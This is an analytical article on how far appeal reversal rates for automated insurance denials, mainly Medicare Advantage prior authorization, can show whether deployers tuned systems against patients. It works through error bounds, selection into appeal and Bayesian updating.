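# What appeal reversal rates reveal about automated decisions tuned against users

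## How automated denials, appeals and deployer settings work

An appeal reversal rate, or overturn rate, is the share of appealed denials that reviewers reverse, wholly or partly. Insurers, benefit agencies and online platforms now use software to score or sort large numbers of requests, and the people they refuse can usually appeal. The organisation that uses such a system and chooses its settings is called its deployer. When most appeals succeed, the cause is sometimes that the deployer set the system to refuse too much, as critics often conclude. A high rate can also result from a faulty model, from a medical record that reached the reviewer late, or from people with strong cases being the most likely to appeal. This makes it difficult to judge how much an overturn rate reveals about the deployer's choices.

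The best-documented example is Medicare Advantage. Medicare is the US federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. More than half of its beneficiaries now get their coverage through Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run. Medicare pays the insurer a fixed monthly amount for each member, however much care the member uses, as the advocacy group Medicare Rights Center explains in *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care*. The insurer keeps what it does not spend, within federal rules on the minimum share of revenue that must go to care. In *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) described this payment model as a potential incentive to deny care.

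Insurers control spending partly through prior authorization, a decision before treatment on whether they will pay. Nearly all Medicare Advantage members need it for some services, mostly expensive ones. Many of the disputes concern post-acute care, meaning care after a hospital stay, whether at home or in a facility. The sums are large: traditional Medicare paid on average $16,000 for a stay in a skilled nursing facility in 2023 and $24,000 for one in an inpatient rehabilitation facility, according to figures in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). (KFF is a health policy research organisation.)

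### One request, from score to outside reviewer

Suppose an 82-year-old woman is in the hospital with a broken hip, and her doctors want to send her to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of therapy. The hospital sends her insurer a request with diagnosis codes and some of her records. The insurer may review the request itself or pass it to a contractor.

Software often reviews a request first, either by applying a fixed rule or by computing a score. ProPublica, in an investigation with the Capitol Forum, described how this works at EviCore, a contractor that reviews requests for more than 100 insurers. EviCore's algorithm estimates each request's chance of approval and immediately approves those with high scores, but it cannot deny any. Requests with lower scores go to nurses and doctors, and only a doctor can issue the final denial.

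Federal law requires this kind of human sign-off in Medicare Advantage. A physician or other appropriate health professional must review any denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it, according to the regulation as reproduced by FindLaw. The reviewer must have a current licence and know Medicare's coverage criteria. The regulation does not specify a minimum time for the review or how much weight the reviewer may give to a score.

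If the reviewer agrees that the patient does not need the facility, the insurer sends a notice with its reason and instructions for appealing. She, her representative or her doctor then has 65 days to ask the same insurer to reconsider, according to Medicare's guide *Appeals in Medicare health plans*. The insurer normally has 30 days to answer a request for care not yet given, or 72 hours if waiting could seriously harm her health. Someone who took no part in the first decision must make the second one. The guide advises appellants to add supporting information, such as a doctor's note, so the second reviewer may well have more evidence than the first.

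An insurer that stands by its denial must automatically forward the case to an outside reviewer. HHS's *Level 2 Appeals* explains that this reviewer is a company with its own doctors, hired by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare. Further appeals go to an administrative law judge, then the Medicare Appeals Council, then a federal court, and the judge and the court each require a minimum sum in dispute. CMS's *Medicare Managed Care Appeals & Grievances* describes a separate fast-track appeal, to a quality improvement organisation outside the plan, for patients whose insurer cuts off care already under way.

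The published overturn rates for prior authorization mostly come from the first of these appeals, where the insurer reverses itself. They are hard to interpret because the insurer may now think the denial was wrong, or may just prefer not to defend it. KFF points out that a loss before the outside reviewer hurts a plan's star ratings, the quality scores that Medicare publishes, so conceding early can be better for the plan when few people appeal anyway. The difference between insurance markets is consistent with this. In 2025 large insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care (plans for people on low incomes) and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). Only Medicare Advantage automatically sends upheld denials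 to an outside reviewer, and HHS OIG has suggested that this may help to explain the gap.

### Four rates that people confuse

Arguments about denials often confuse four quantities. The denial rate is the share of all requests that the deployer refuses. The appeal rate is the share of those denials that someone appeals, and the overturn rate is the share of appealed denials that a reviewer reverses. The wrong-denial share is the share of all denials, appealed or not, that should have been approvals. Critics usually want to know the wrong-denial share but quote the overturn rate.

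The table's figures for all services come from KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). Its figures for post-acute care come from the inspector general's study of 19 insurers in June 2024, which includes HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) and a companion report.

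| | Calculation | All services, 2024 | Skilled nursing facilities | Inpatient rehabilitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial rate | denials ÷ requests | 7.7% | 12% | 54% |
| Appeal rate | appeals ÷ denials | 11.5% | 18% | 31% |
| Overturn rate | reversals ÷ appeals | 80.7% | 95% | 43% |
| Wrong-denial share | denials that should have been approvals ÷ denials | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Insurers denied inpatient rehabilitation more than four times as often as skilled nursing, but they reversed rehabilitation denials less than half as often on appeal. Which service looks more worrying therefore depends on whether they are ranked by denial rate or overturn rate.

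Insurers issued 4.1 million denials in 2024. Patients and doctors appealed roughly 470,000 of them and won about 380,000 of those appeals. Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million, and the overturn rate cannot be applied to them because people who appeal differ from people who do not. Finding the share of denials that were wrong requires an independent re-review, in which someone other than the appellants takes a random sample of past decisions, or all of them, and checks each one.

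The counts also mix small disputes with large ones. In KFF's figures, an insurer that approves 10 of 14 requested therapy sessions has issued a denial, and a partial reversal on appeal counts as an overturned denial.

### The settings a deployer controls

Before any request arrives, a deployer makes several choices that can each change the denial rate. One is what the model predicts. EviCore's score estimates the chance that reviewers would approve a request, which only indirectly reflects what the patient needs. A model built on past approvals will repeat any errors in them. Other tools, such as nH Predict, now the subject of a lawsuit against UnitedHealth, predict the length of a stay from the records of similar patients. A forecast that is accurate for the average patient can still be wrong for one who heals slowly.

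Another setting is the decision threshold, the score at which a system switches from approving to denying. EviCore uses a threshold for human review, which some insiders call "the dial". Former employees told ProPublica that if the company wants more denials, for example, it can send every request that scores below 95% to its reviewers, and if it wants fewer, it can lower the threshold to 75%. A request that scores 80% would then be approved without review. Cigna, which owns EviCore, replied that the company uses algorithms only to speed up approvals and reduce paperwork. Both accounts can be true, because an algorithm that can only approve requests still affects the number of denials by determining how many requests reach the people who can deny them. A higher threshold does not make any given denial wrong, since closer review may also catch scans that patients do not need.

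When documents are missing, the deployer also decides whether to deny the request or call the hospital and ask for them. In 2016 CMS told insurers to do more to obtain missing information. Its auditors had repeatedly found that insurers made too little effort, and CMS said in its *Guidance on Outreach for Information to Support Coverage Decisions* (2016) that this led to unnecessary denials and additional appeals. A lawsuit against another contractor, Carelon, alleged that the company had set its fax machines to accept only 5 to 10 pages and then denied longer requests for lack of documentation. Carelon denied the allegations and settled for $13 million in 2022 without admitting fault.

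Whether staff may depart from the output matters at least as much as the output. A prediction is advice if a nurse can overrule it without explanation, but the same prediction works more like a rule if she has to justify every departure to a manager. David Lipschutz of the Center for Medicare Advocacy, whose group has reviewed many such denials, told the reporters Ross and Herman that insurers describe the algorithm as "suggestive" but that it "ends up being a hard-and-fast rule".

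Contractors' pay is also a setting. Some insurers pay EviCore a flat rate. Under what the industry calls a risk contract, EviCore takes responsibility for the claims. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans, for example, and EviCore holds the cost below that, EviCore keeps the difference or shares it with the insurer.

The last factor is how difficult it is to appeal. In Medicare Advantage, federal rules set much of the process, including the deadline and the automatic referral to the outside reviewer, but the insurer still writes the letters and answers the phone. The Medicare Rights Center often hears from people who do not know how to start an appeal. A more difficult process lowers the appeal rate and can raise or lower the overturn rate, depending on who gives up, even though the denials themselves do not change.

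Deployer tuning means choices of this kind that shift decisions against the people whose cases are being decided. It need not involve software, since a quota for reviewers can have the same effect as a threshold.

### Why a reviewer reverses a denial

If the woman with the broken hip appeals and wins, at least four different sequences of events could have led to that result.

The first decision may have been a model error, a wrong output that the insurer neither sought nor knowingly left in place. For example, a software fault may have matched her with patients who had much milder fractures. Or the insurer may have tuned the system, for instance by telling staff to hold every patient to the predicted length of stay. A third possibility is careless human review, where the doctor signed the denial without reading the therapist's notes, which were in the file and showed that she could not stand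 unaided. Finally, the notes may have been missing from the file until the hospital sent them with the appeal, in which case the first reviewer decided correctly on the evidence available.

Appeal records show the same sequence of denial, appeal and reversal whatever the reason for the reversal. KFF therefore says the high overturn rate could mean either that insurers should have approved the requests at the outset or that the requests lacked the necessary documents. EviCore favours the second explanation for its own denials, saying that missing information is the most common reason for them.

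These explanations also overlap. Gail Miller, a physician who worked at EviCore, told ProPublica that her supervisor required at least 15 decisions an hour, or one every four minutes. A doctor who misses a page at that speed has been careless, but the employer set the speed. Similarly, hospitals do send incomplete files, but the CMS audits show that insurers did too little to complete them. So "new information on appeal" clears the deployer of blame only if the deployer made a fair attempt to get that information before the first decision.

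CMS is piloting the collection of individual case records from Medicare Advantage insurers and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. For coverage decisions, the draft specifications in CMS's *Service Level Data Collection for Initial Determinations and Appeals* (2025) include the reason for each denial, the reviewer's qualifications and whether an outside vendor took part, but not why an insurer reversed itself or whether an algorithm scored the request. Researchers will be able to see which vendors' denials are overturned most often on appeal, but will still have to guess why.

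A deployer that inherits an error is harder to classify. Suppose an insurer buys a model that underestimates how long stroke patients need in a facility. The insurer did not ask for this, and in the first months it is an ordinary model error. Then stroke patients win nearly all their appeals, an analyst writes a memo about the pattern, and the insurer leaves the model alone. It is awkward to call this tuning, because nobody has changed a setting. But it is no longer innocent error either, because the insurer now knows about the fault and has decided to live with it (and, under a fixed payment, to profit from it). The case differs from both because of when the deployer learned of the fault and what it did next.

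An overturn rate of 95% gives an insurer a strong reason to look for a fault, though it does not show that anyone wanted the denials. The insurer also has the figure before anyone else does. Cigna says that EviCore routinely monitors the outcomes of appeals. A company that does so will find it hard to claim it didn't know about a pattern that persists for years.

### Misalignment with the person decided about

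AI researchers often use "misaligned" for a system that pursues something its makers did not intend. But a denial system can do exactly what its operator wants and still act against the patient. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini et al., 2024) provides the basis for a wider use of the term. It treats alignment as a relationship among four parties: the AI system, its user, its developer and society. A system is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at the expense of another, such as the developer at the expense of the user. The paper notes that developers usually want to serve users but also have commercial aims.

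The idea of developer-over-user misalignment comes from work on AI assistants, so it needs some adjusting to fit insurance. The deployer takes the developer's place, since the insurer that chooses the threshold may have bought the software from another company. The patient takes the user's place, although she never uses the system and may not know it exists. With those changes, the idea covers deployer tuning, which is also called deployer-induced misalignment.

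The word "disproportionately" matters in that definition because every denial disappoints someone, and refusing a useless procedure is not misalignment. Medicare Advantage has a standard for judging this, because federal rules since 2024 have barred insurers from using prior authorization to make coverage more restrictive than traditional Medicare's. A system that regularly refuses care covered under those rules, to the insurer's profit, favours the insurer disproportionately, even if it follows its instructions faithfully.

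Model error is harder to place in this scheme. Gabriel and colleagues have a separate category for failures that harm the user and benefit nobody, such as a technology breaking. But an insurer that receives a fixed payment saves money on every wrong denial that goes uncontested, including those it did not intend. An investigator therefore cannot use the saving to tell tuning from error, and has to establish who chose the setting and what they knew about its effects.

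## What an overturn rate can prove, worked through with numbers

Before an investigator can ask who caused the wrong denials, someone has to work out how many there were, and appeal records pin that number down only within limits. Suppose people appeal a share *a* of all denials and reviewers overturn a share *r* of those appeals. Suppose, too, that every appeal ruling is correct. The reviewers have then found a share *a·r* of all denials to be wrong. Nobody has checked the unappealed share, 1 − *a*, which may contain no wrong denials or nothing else. The wrong-denial share, *W*, therefore lies in this range:

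*a·r* ≤ *W* ≤ *a·r* + (1 − *a*)

With 1,000 denials, 100 appeals and 80 reversals (proportions not far from those in Medicare Advantage), *W* is between 8% and 98%. If the reviewers had reversed only 20 of the 100, the range would be 2% to 92%, so quadrupling the overturn rate raises each limit by just six percentage points. More appeals would narrow the range, because its width is 1 − *a* whatever the overturn rate. If 600 people had appealed and 80% had won, the range would be 48% to 88%.

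### Limits that hold whoever appeals

The lower limit is useful because it holds no matter who appeals. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a theoretical paper by three Meta employees, works this out for posts that a platform removes. If the people who appeal are unrepresentative, the limit may be far below the true figure, but it cannot be above it.

They use the limit to test promises. A platform might promise that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then remove a million posts and reverse 47,000 of those removals on appeal. It has then conceded that 4.7% were wrong, so it has missed its target. Showing this requires no sampling and no assumptions about the people who appealed. The conclusion would fail only if more than 36% of the reversals were undeserved. The 30,001st reversal is enough to show that the platform broke its promise, however many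 appeals are still pending.

The relevant ratio is reversals divided by all denials, which is much smaller than the overturn rate. If people appeal only 2% of an insurer's denials and the insurer loses 95% of those appeals, 1.9% of its denials are reversed. The insurer may have made many more errors than that, but its appeal records would not prove that it had missed a 3% error target.

Both limits assume that reviewers rule correctly. If a reviewer wrongly upholds a denial, the true *W* can rise above the upper limit, but the lower limit still holds. The lower limit fails when a reviewer reverses a correct denial, perhaps because conceding is cheaper than arguing. New evidence has the same effect if "wrong" means wrong given the file the first reviewer had. Suppose 32 of the 80 successful appeals in the example turned on a document that arrived late. The lower limit for decisions that were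 wrong when the insurer made them then drops from 8% to 4.8%. *Reviewing the Reviewer* (2026), which examines e-commerce appeals, offers weak evidence that successful appeals depend on extra investigation. In 27 cases, appeals that ended in a reversal involved an average of 4.9 investigative steps, compared with 2.0 for the rest.

A low count of reversals proves very little. The first and second reviewers may misread the rules in the same way and so get the same cases wrong. Agarwal and colleagues also point out that a platform can reduce its reversals by granting fewer appeals, without correcting any decisions.

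Lowering the upper limit requires an assumption about the people who did not appeal. Economists faced the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic with people who had not been tested. Illinois had tested only about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, showed that even with perfect tests, the infection rate could lie anywhere in a range more than 99 percentage points wide. They then assumed that infection was at least as common among tested people as among untested people, which was reasonable when doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. They also assumed that at most 40% of the people who tested negative were infected. These assumptions reduced the upper limit for Illinois to 51.7%. A follow-up paper, *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020), obtained considerably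 tighter limits while still restricting only the direction of selection.

The equivalent assumption about who appeals is that wrongly denied people are at least as likely to appeal as rightly denied people. If so, the share of errors is no higher among unappealed denials than among appealed ones, and *W* cannot exceed the overturn rate. In the example, this lowers the upper limit on *W* from 98% to 80%. The assumption is plausible, but some wrongly denied patients may be too ill to appeal, while healthier people with weak cases are able to.

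### Two worlds with the same appeal record

A range of 8% to 80% is still very wide, but appeal records cannot narrow it further. Two hypothetical worlds show why. In world A, the deployer's system is fairly good and people know when they have good grounds to appeal. In world B, the system is terrible and people appeal at random.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 130 | 940 |
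| Who appeals | half of the wrongly denied, 0.5% of the rightly denied | 6.9% of everyone |
| Appeals | about 69 | about 69 |
| Reversals | about 65 | about 65 |
| Overturn rate | 94% | 94% |
| Wrong-denial share | 13% | 94% |

In world A, 65 of the 130 wrongly denied people appeal, along with about four of the 870 others. Reviewers reverse 65 of these roughly 69 denials, or about 94%. In world B, 69 people appeal at random, and about 65 of them win because 94% of all denials are wrong. A newspaper could correctly report in either world that 94% of appeals succeed, but a reader who concluded that 94% of the denials were wrong would be right only in world B.

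The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds, where 94% is about 15 to 1:

overturn odds = wrong-denial odds × (appeal rate of the wrongly denied ÷ appeal rate of the rightly denied)

The term in brackets measures selection into appeal. In world A it is 100 (50% divided by 0.5%), and it turns wrong-denial odds of 0.15 into overturn odds of 15. In world B it is 1, so the overturn rate and the wrong-denial share are equal. Other values of this selection ratio give other answers for the same 94%:

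| How much likelier the wrongly denied are to appeal | Wrong-denial share implied by a 94% overturn rate |
|---|---|
| equally likely | 94% |
| 5 times | 75% |
| 20 times | 43% |
| 100 times | 13% |

Appeal records supply two figures, the appeal rate and the overturn rate, but there are three unknowns: the share of denials that were wrong (*W*), the appeal rate among people wrongly denied, and the appeal rate among people rightly denied. For every *W* inside the limits, some pair of appeal rates reproduces the records exactly. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in databases where people report harm from a system. Its formula converts reports into a rate of harm, but it needs the rates at which harmed and unharmed people report, and nobody can estimate those from the reports alone.

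### What the deployer's costs imply

Suppose an audit had measured *W* directly and found it to be high. A simple model of the decision shows what that would imply about the deployer.

Let *p* be the system's estimate of the chance that a person is eligible. Approving risks a wrongful payment, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_pay. Denying risks a wrongful denial, with an expected cost of *p* × C_deny. A deployer that wants to keep its expected costs down will deny when *p* × C_deny is less than (1 − *p*) × C_pay, which rearranges to:

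deny if *p* < *t*, where *t* = C_pay / (C_pay + C_deny)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the general version of this rule. If the two errors are equally bad, the decision threshold *t* is 0.5. A deployer that considers a wrongful denial four times as bad as a wrongful payment will use 0.2, and one that reverses that ratio will use 0.8.

Now suppose the score is calibrated, meaning that 30% of the people who score 30% are eligible, and the same holds at every other score. Everyone the system denies scores below *t*. The wrong-denial share, *W*, is the average of those scores, so it is also below *t*. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, for example, *W* is half of *t*.

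A wrong-denial share above one half therefore means that the score was miscalibrated, that the deployer treated wrongful payments as worse than wrongful denials, or both. (If people make the final decision, *p* has to reflect their judgment as well as the software's.) A share below one half does not show that the deployer gave wrongful denials at least equal weight. If scores are evenly spread, a deployer that denies every claim scoring below 0.8 still has a wrong-denial share of only 40%.

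C_deny is the cost to the deployer, so it includes the patient's pain only if something makes the deployer care. Elkan notes that a cost table makes sense only if errors cost more than correct decisions. Otherwise, the cheapest policy may be to treat everyone the same way. For example, an insurer on a fixed payment that looked only at cash would gain from uncontested wrongful denials, so C_deny would usually be negative and its best policy would be to deny everything. Real insurers approve most requests, presumably because the law, quality ratings and the risk of losing members make wrongful denials expensive. The threshold depends on how expensive those denials are.

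Even with data on every decision, it is hard to tell a miscalibrated score from a lopsided weighting of errors without assuming something about one of them. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. If a judge's preferences may depend on every characteristic of the defendant, any pattern of decisions is consistent with accurate predictions. A researcher can narrow the possibilities by assuming that some characteristics, such as a record of missed court dates, change only the judge's prediction and not the judge's preferences. With assumptions of this kind, and using the near-random assignment of judges to cases to bound the missing outcomes, Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges made systematic prediction mistakes. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference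 Learning* (2021) instead infers how a decision-maker weighs different errors, by assuming that the person minimises expected loss.

The rule that *W* stays below *t* need not hold for appealed cases, because calibration describes everyone with a given score, and the people who appeal are not typical of that group. A patient who scores 10% may know from her surgeon that she plainly meets the criteria. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, Shavell (1995) argued that appeals are worth having because they let society use what the losing side knows about mistakes, at low cost, since reviewers need to look at only some of the cases. If only people who had been wrongly denied appealed, the overturn rate would be 100% even if just one denial in a thousand were wrong.

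World A is consistent with a calibrated score and a threshold of 0.2. Its deployer could count a wrongful denial as four times as bad as a wrongful payment, which is hardly tuning the system against users, and still lose 94% of its appeals.

### Which disputes reach a reviewer

Legal scholars have studied this kind of selection for forty years, starting with *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Priest and Klein, 1984), which models which lawsuits go to trial and which settle. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) explains that model and reviews the tests of it.

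In the model, each dispute is a point on a line that measures how far the defendant's behaviour departed from the legal standard. In a negligence case, a more careless defendant is further to the right, and the plaintiff wins any case to the right of the standard. Each side estimates where its case lies, with some random error, and works out the plaintiff's chance of winning from that. They settle unless the plaintiff's estimate of that chance exceeds the defendant's by more than (*C* − *S*)/*J*, where *C* is the total cost of a trial, *S* the total cost of settling and *J* the damages at stake.

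Gaps that large arise mostly in close cases. Suppose the plaintiff's estimate is exactly on the legal standard and the defendant's is one standard deviation to the left. They put the plaintiff's chances at 50% and 16%, and a trial is likely. If both estimates are two standard deviations further left, the figures are 2.2% and 0.1%. Both sides then expect the plaintiff to lose, and the gap between their figures is too small to make a trial likely. The cases that go to trial therefore cluster around the standard, with about as many on each side. As the parties' predictions improve, the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% wherever the standard lies, provided both sides have the same amount at stake. Priest and Klein concluded that researchers could learn nothing about the law or the quality of cases from win rates.

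The selection effect has held up much better than the 50% prediction. Lee and Klerman (2016) proved in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* that both follow from the model. But in models where one party knows more than the other, almost any win rate is possible and the better-informed party tends to win. Most studies of real trials find win rates other than 50%, though Joel Waldfogel found rates close to 50% where few cases went to trial.

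The best test of selection that Klerman and Lee describe comes from David Studdert and Michelle Mello, who had experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, both settled and tried. Only 10% of the claims that involved a medical error went to trial, against 23% of those that did not. Klerman found another test in thirteenth-century England, where judges for a time took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had settled. Juries convicted in 37% of the settled cases and 82% of the others. However, Helland, Klerman and Lee found in *Maybe There Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (2018) that settlements in New York closely resembled court awards. This may mean that selection there was small or absent, although they showed that the standard models could also fit the data.

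The way cases are counted raises the success rate of appeals against denials relative to that of trials. When a defendant settles a hopeless case before trial, the case drops out of the win rate, but when an insurer gives up a hopeless denial on appeal, the case counts as a win for the patient. The patient and her doctor also usually know more about her condition than the insurer does. For both reasons, 50% is the wrong benchmark, and an overturn rate of 94% isn't suspicious just because it is far above 50%.

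Reversal rates also depend on whether the reviewers choose their own cases. *Reversal, Dissent, and Variability in State Supreme Courts* (Eisenberg and Miller, 2009) examined 7,055 decisions by US state supreme courts in 2003 and found that the judges reversed 51.6% of the cases they had chosen to hear and 28.1% of those they were obliged to hear. The judges probably chose many cases because something looked wrong, so the higher reversal rate doesn't show that lower courts had decided those cases with less care.

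### Errors that nobody appeals

People approved by mistake have no reason to appeal, so appeal records contain wrongful denials but no wrongful approvals. The records therefore can't be used to work out the balance between the two kinds of error, which is one of the better clues to where the threshold is.

Suppose a system receives 10,000 requests with calibrated scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold of 0.5, it makes 1,250 wrongful denials and 1,250 wrongful approvals. With a threshold of 0.8, it makes 3,200 wrongful denials and 200 wrongful approvals. Anyone who could count both kinds of error would see the difference, but an appeals office would see only people with good cases at either threshold.

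In the 1990s, some reports similarly accused shops of using checkout scanners to overcharge on purpose. Customer complaints could not have shown whether this was true, since few people complain about paying too little. *Pricing accuracy at grocery stores and other retail stores using scanners* (1998) instead used checks of 146,518 items in more than 2,000 stores. The price was right 96% of the time, and undercharges were more common than overcharges. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) checked another 107,096 items for *Price Check II* in the same year and found that errors were evenly split between the two. Among items on sale, however, the FTC reported that two thirds of the errors were overcharges. Errors can therefore balance overall but still favor one side in a particular category. An insurer's errors might likewise balance out for scans but go heavily against patients who need a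 nursing facility. The official US manual for price inspectors, NIST's *Examination Procedure for Price Verification* (2015), now includes the ratio of overcharges to undercharges among its accuracy requirements.

### Observations that separate tuning from error

A high overturn rate is evidence of deployer tuning only to the extent that it is likelier under tuning than under the other explanations. Bayes' rule puts this in odds:

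odds of tuning afterwards = odds of tuning before × (chance of a high rate if tuned ÷ chance of a high rate if not tuned)

Suppose 80% of tuned systems have high overturn rates, as do 60% of untuned ones. Seeing a high rate would then raise the odds of tuning by a third. The increase is modest because selection, late documents and model error also produce high rates. Better evidence would be something that tuning often produces and these other causes seldom do.

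The direction of the errors is one possible sign of tuning. An untuned model should make some mistakes in the applicant's favour, so if an independent re-review finds thousands of wrongful denials and hardly any wrongful approvals, that suggests the threshold or the staff rules are the cause. This evidence is not conclusive, because a bug that drops a page from every file will also produce errors in one direction, even if nobody intended it.

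A jump in denials when a setting changes is stronger evidence, particularly if the applicants stay the same. Even overturn rates become informative in such a comparison, because the unknown selection ratio in the odds formula above cancels out if it stays constant. Suppose it does, and the overturn rate rises from 60% to 75% after a new staff rule. The overturn odds double from 1.5 to 3, so the odds that a denial is wrong also double. If 10% of denials were wrong before the rule, about 18% are wrong after it.

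Klerman and Lee give some support for comparisons of this kind. Theory allows researchers to draw some conclusions from how win rates differ over time or between decision-makers, contrary to what Priest and Klein believed. Klerman and Lee know of only one direct test, Peter Siegelman and John Donohue's study of employment discrimination suits. Siegelman and Donohue expected weaker cases to reach the courts in recessions, when people who lose their jobs have more reason to sue, and the plaintiffs' win rate did fall.

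The same test also shows that the win rate can change when the mix of plaintiffs changes, even if the law does not. If an insurer makes appeals harder in the same month that it tightens its rules, the selection ratio will change too. An analyst can allow for this by setting a limit on how far the ratio could have moved. If it rose by at most 25%, a doubling of the overturn odds still implies that the wrong-denial odds rose by at least 60%. Dai and colleagues use the same method to compare groups of people. If a group makes up 1.75 times its expected share of reports, and no group over-reports by more than 25%, its members suffer harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average.

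If two insurers use the same tool on similar patients and one denies 8% of requests while the other denies 20%, a fault in the tool is a poor explanation for the gap, because both insurers have the same fault. The gap comes from the threshold, the instructions to staff or the contract. This reasoning depends on the patients being similar, which is hard to establish. A model trained on city hospitals may work badly for an insurer with mostly rural members, and that insurer's denial rate would then differ even if both used the same settings.

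Denials that track the price of a service are informative because a patient's medical eligibility doesn't depend on what the insurer pays for her care. A bank approving card payments, by contrast, can rationally refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. In Elkan's example, the bank loses the full amount if it approves a fraud and earns 2% if it approves a legitimate purchase. Refusing a fraud gains it $20 by preventing crime, while refusing a legitimate purchase loses it $20 in goodwill. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 purchase unless it is at least 85% likely to be legitimate, and a $1,000 purchase unless it is at least 96% likely.

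That result assumes that a wrongful refusal costs about $20 however large the purchase. But someone wrongly refused a month of rehabilitation usually loses much more than someone wrongly refused a scan. If C_deny rose in proportion to C_pay, the threshold would be the same at every price. A threshold that rises with the price therefore suggests that the deployer is counting its own costs and leaving out much of the patient's loss. The clearest case would be a facility whose daily rate goes up on 1 January while its patients stay the same. Even then, an insurer might answer that expensive care deserves closer review, which finds more requests that really are ineligible. Someone would have to re-review the extra denials to settle whether they were correct.

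The last observation is that the deployer changes nothing after seeing the reversals. If a conscientious company has a 30% chance each quarter of fixing a fault that its appeals have exposed, the chance that the fault survives two years is 0.7⁸, or about 6%. A company that likes the fault will almost certainly leave it alone, so a fault that remains after two years is strong evidence that the company likes it. But this reasoning applies only if there was a fault to fix and someone who could fix it knew about it. In world A, the deployer would keep losing 94% of its appeals indefinitely, but an honest analyst who read the files might find 65 unrelated mistakes with no common cause. And in a large company, the people who handle appeals may never speak to the people who maintain the model.

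### One update with illustrative probabilities

Suppose an investigator considers four explanations for an insurer's high overturn rate and, for simplicity, treats them as mutually exclusive. All the probabilities below are invented. The investigator initially gives tuning a 20% chance, then learns that reviewers overturn more than 80% of appealed denials. Later, the investigator finds that denials for comparable patients rose by half in the month the insurer switched to a contract that lets its contractor keep part of the savings.

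| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance of the high overturn rate | Probability after the overturn rate | Chance of the jump in denials | Probability after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer tuning | 20% | 80% | 24% | 50% | 67% |
| Model error | 20% | 70% | 21% | 15% | 18% |
| Missing paperwork | 30% | 60% | 27% | 5% | 8% |
| Selection into appeal, with few errors overall | 30% | 60% | 27% | 5% | 8% |

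For each explanation, the investigator multiplies its starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation is true, then rescales the four results to add up to 100%. Tuning has a starting probability of 20% and would produce the observed overturn rate 80% of the time, which gives 16%. The four products sum to 66%, and 16 divided by 66 is 24%. The overturn rate, the figure that makes the headlines, therefore raises the probability of tuning by four points, from 20% to 24%. The jump in denials raises it by 43 points, because the jump would be ten times as likely under tuning as under missing paperwork or selection.

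The result is sensitive to the 15% in the row for model error. That figure is based on the assumption that the software probably did not change when the contract did. If the contractor also installed a new version of its model that month, a faulty update would explain the jump about as well as the new incentive would. Raising the 15% to 50% lowers the probability of tuning from 67% to 48% and puts model error at 42%. The investigator would then want to find another insurer that received the new software but kept its old contract.

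## Appeal records from Medicare Advantage insurers

Medicare Advantage insurers must report to CMS every year how many prior authorization requests they decided, how many they denied, how many denials people appealed and how those appeals ended. CMS runs validation checks on the filings, and KFF has compiled them into a series that starts in 2019. The filings give totals for each contract but don't break them down by service.

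| Year | Requests per member | Denial rate | Appeal rate | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.7 | 5.7% | 7.5% | over 80% |
| 2020 | 1.4 | 5.6% | 10.2% | over 80% |
| 2021 | 1.5 | 5.8% | 10.6% | 82% |
| 2022 | 1.7 | 7.4% | 9.9% | 83.2% |
| 2023 | 1.8 | 6.4% | 11.7% | 81.7% |
| 2024 | 1.7 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% |

The denial rates for the first three years come from Fierce Healthcare's *KFF: A look at prior authorization trends in Medicare Advantage*. The 82% for 2021 comes from KFF's *Over 35 Million Prior Authorization Requests Were Submitted to Medicare Advantage Plans*, which used a slightly smaller count of requests than KFF's later reports. For 2021 and 2023, KFF left out Anthem contracts that had failed the validation checks.

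According to the American Hospital Association's *Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests increase by 9 million in 3 years*, insurers decided 37 million prior authorization requests in 2019 and nearly 53 million in 2024. Over the same period, denials roughly doubled, from about 2.1 million to 4.1 million, partly because membership grew from 22 million to 33 million. Reversals on appeal roughly tripled, from about 130,000 to 380,000. The overturn rate barely changed, so that figure alone would not show these increases.

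The number of people wrongly denied can rise even when the overturn rate stays flat. Between 2021 and 2022, insurers raised their denial rate from 5.8% to 7.4%, while the overturn rate rose by about one percentage point. If selection into appeal stayed the same, the extra denials were about as likely to be wrong as the earlier ones, so the number of people wrongly denied rose roughly in line with the number of denials.

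### Differences between insurers

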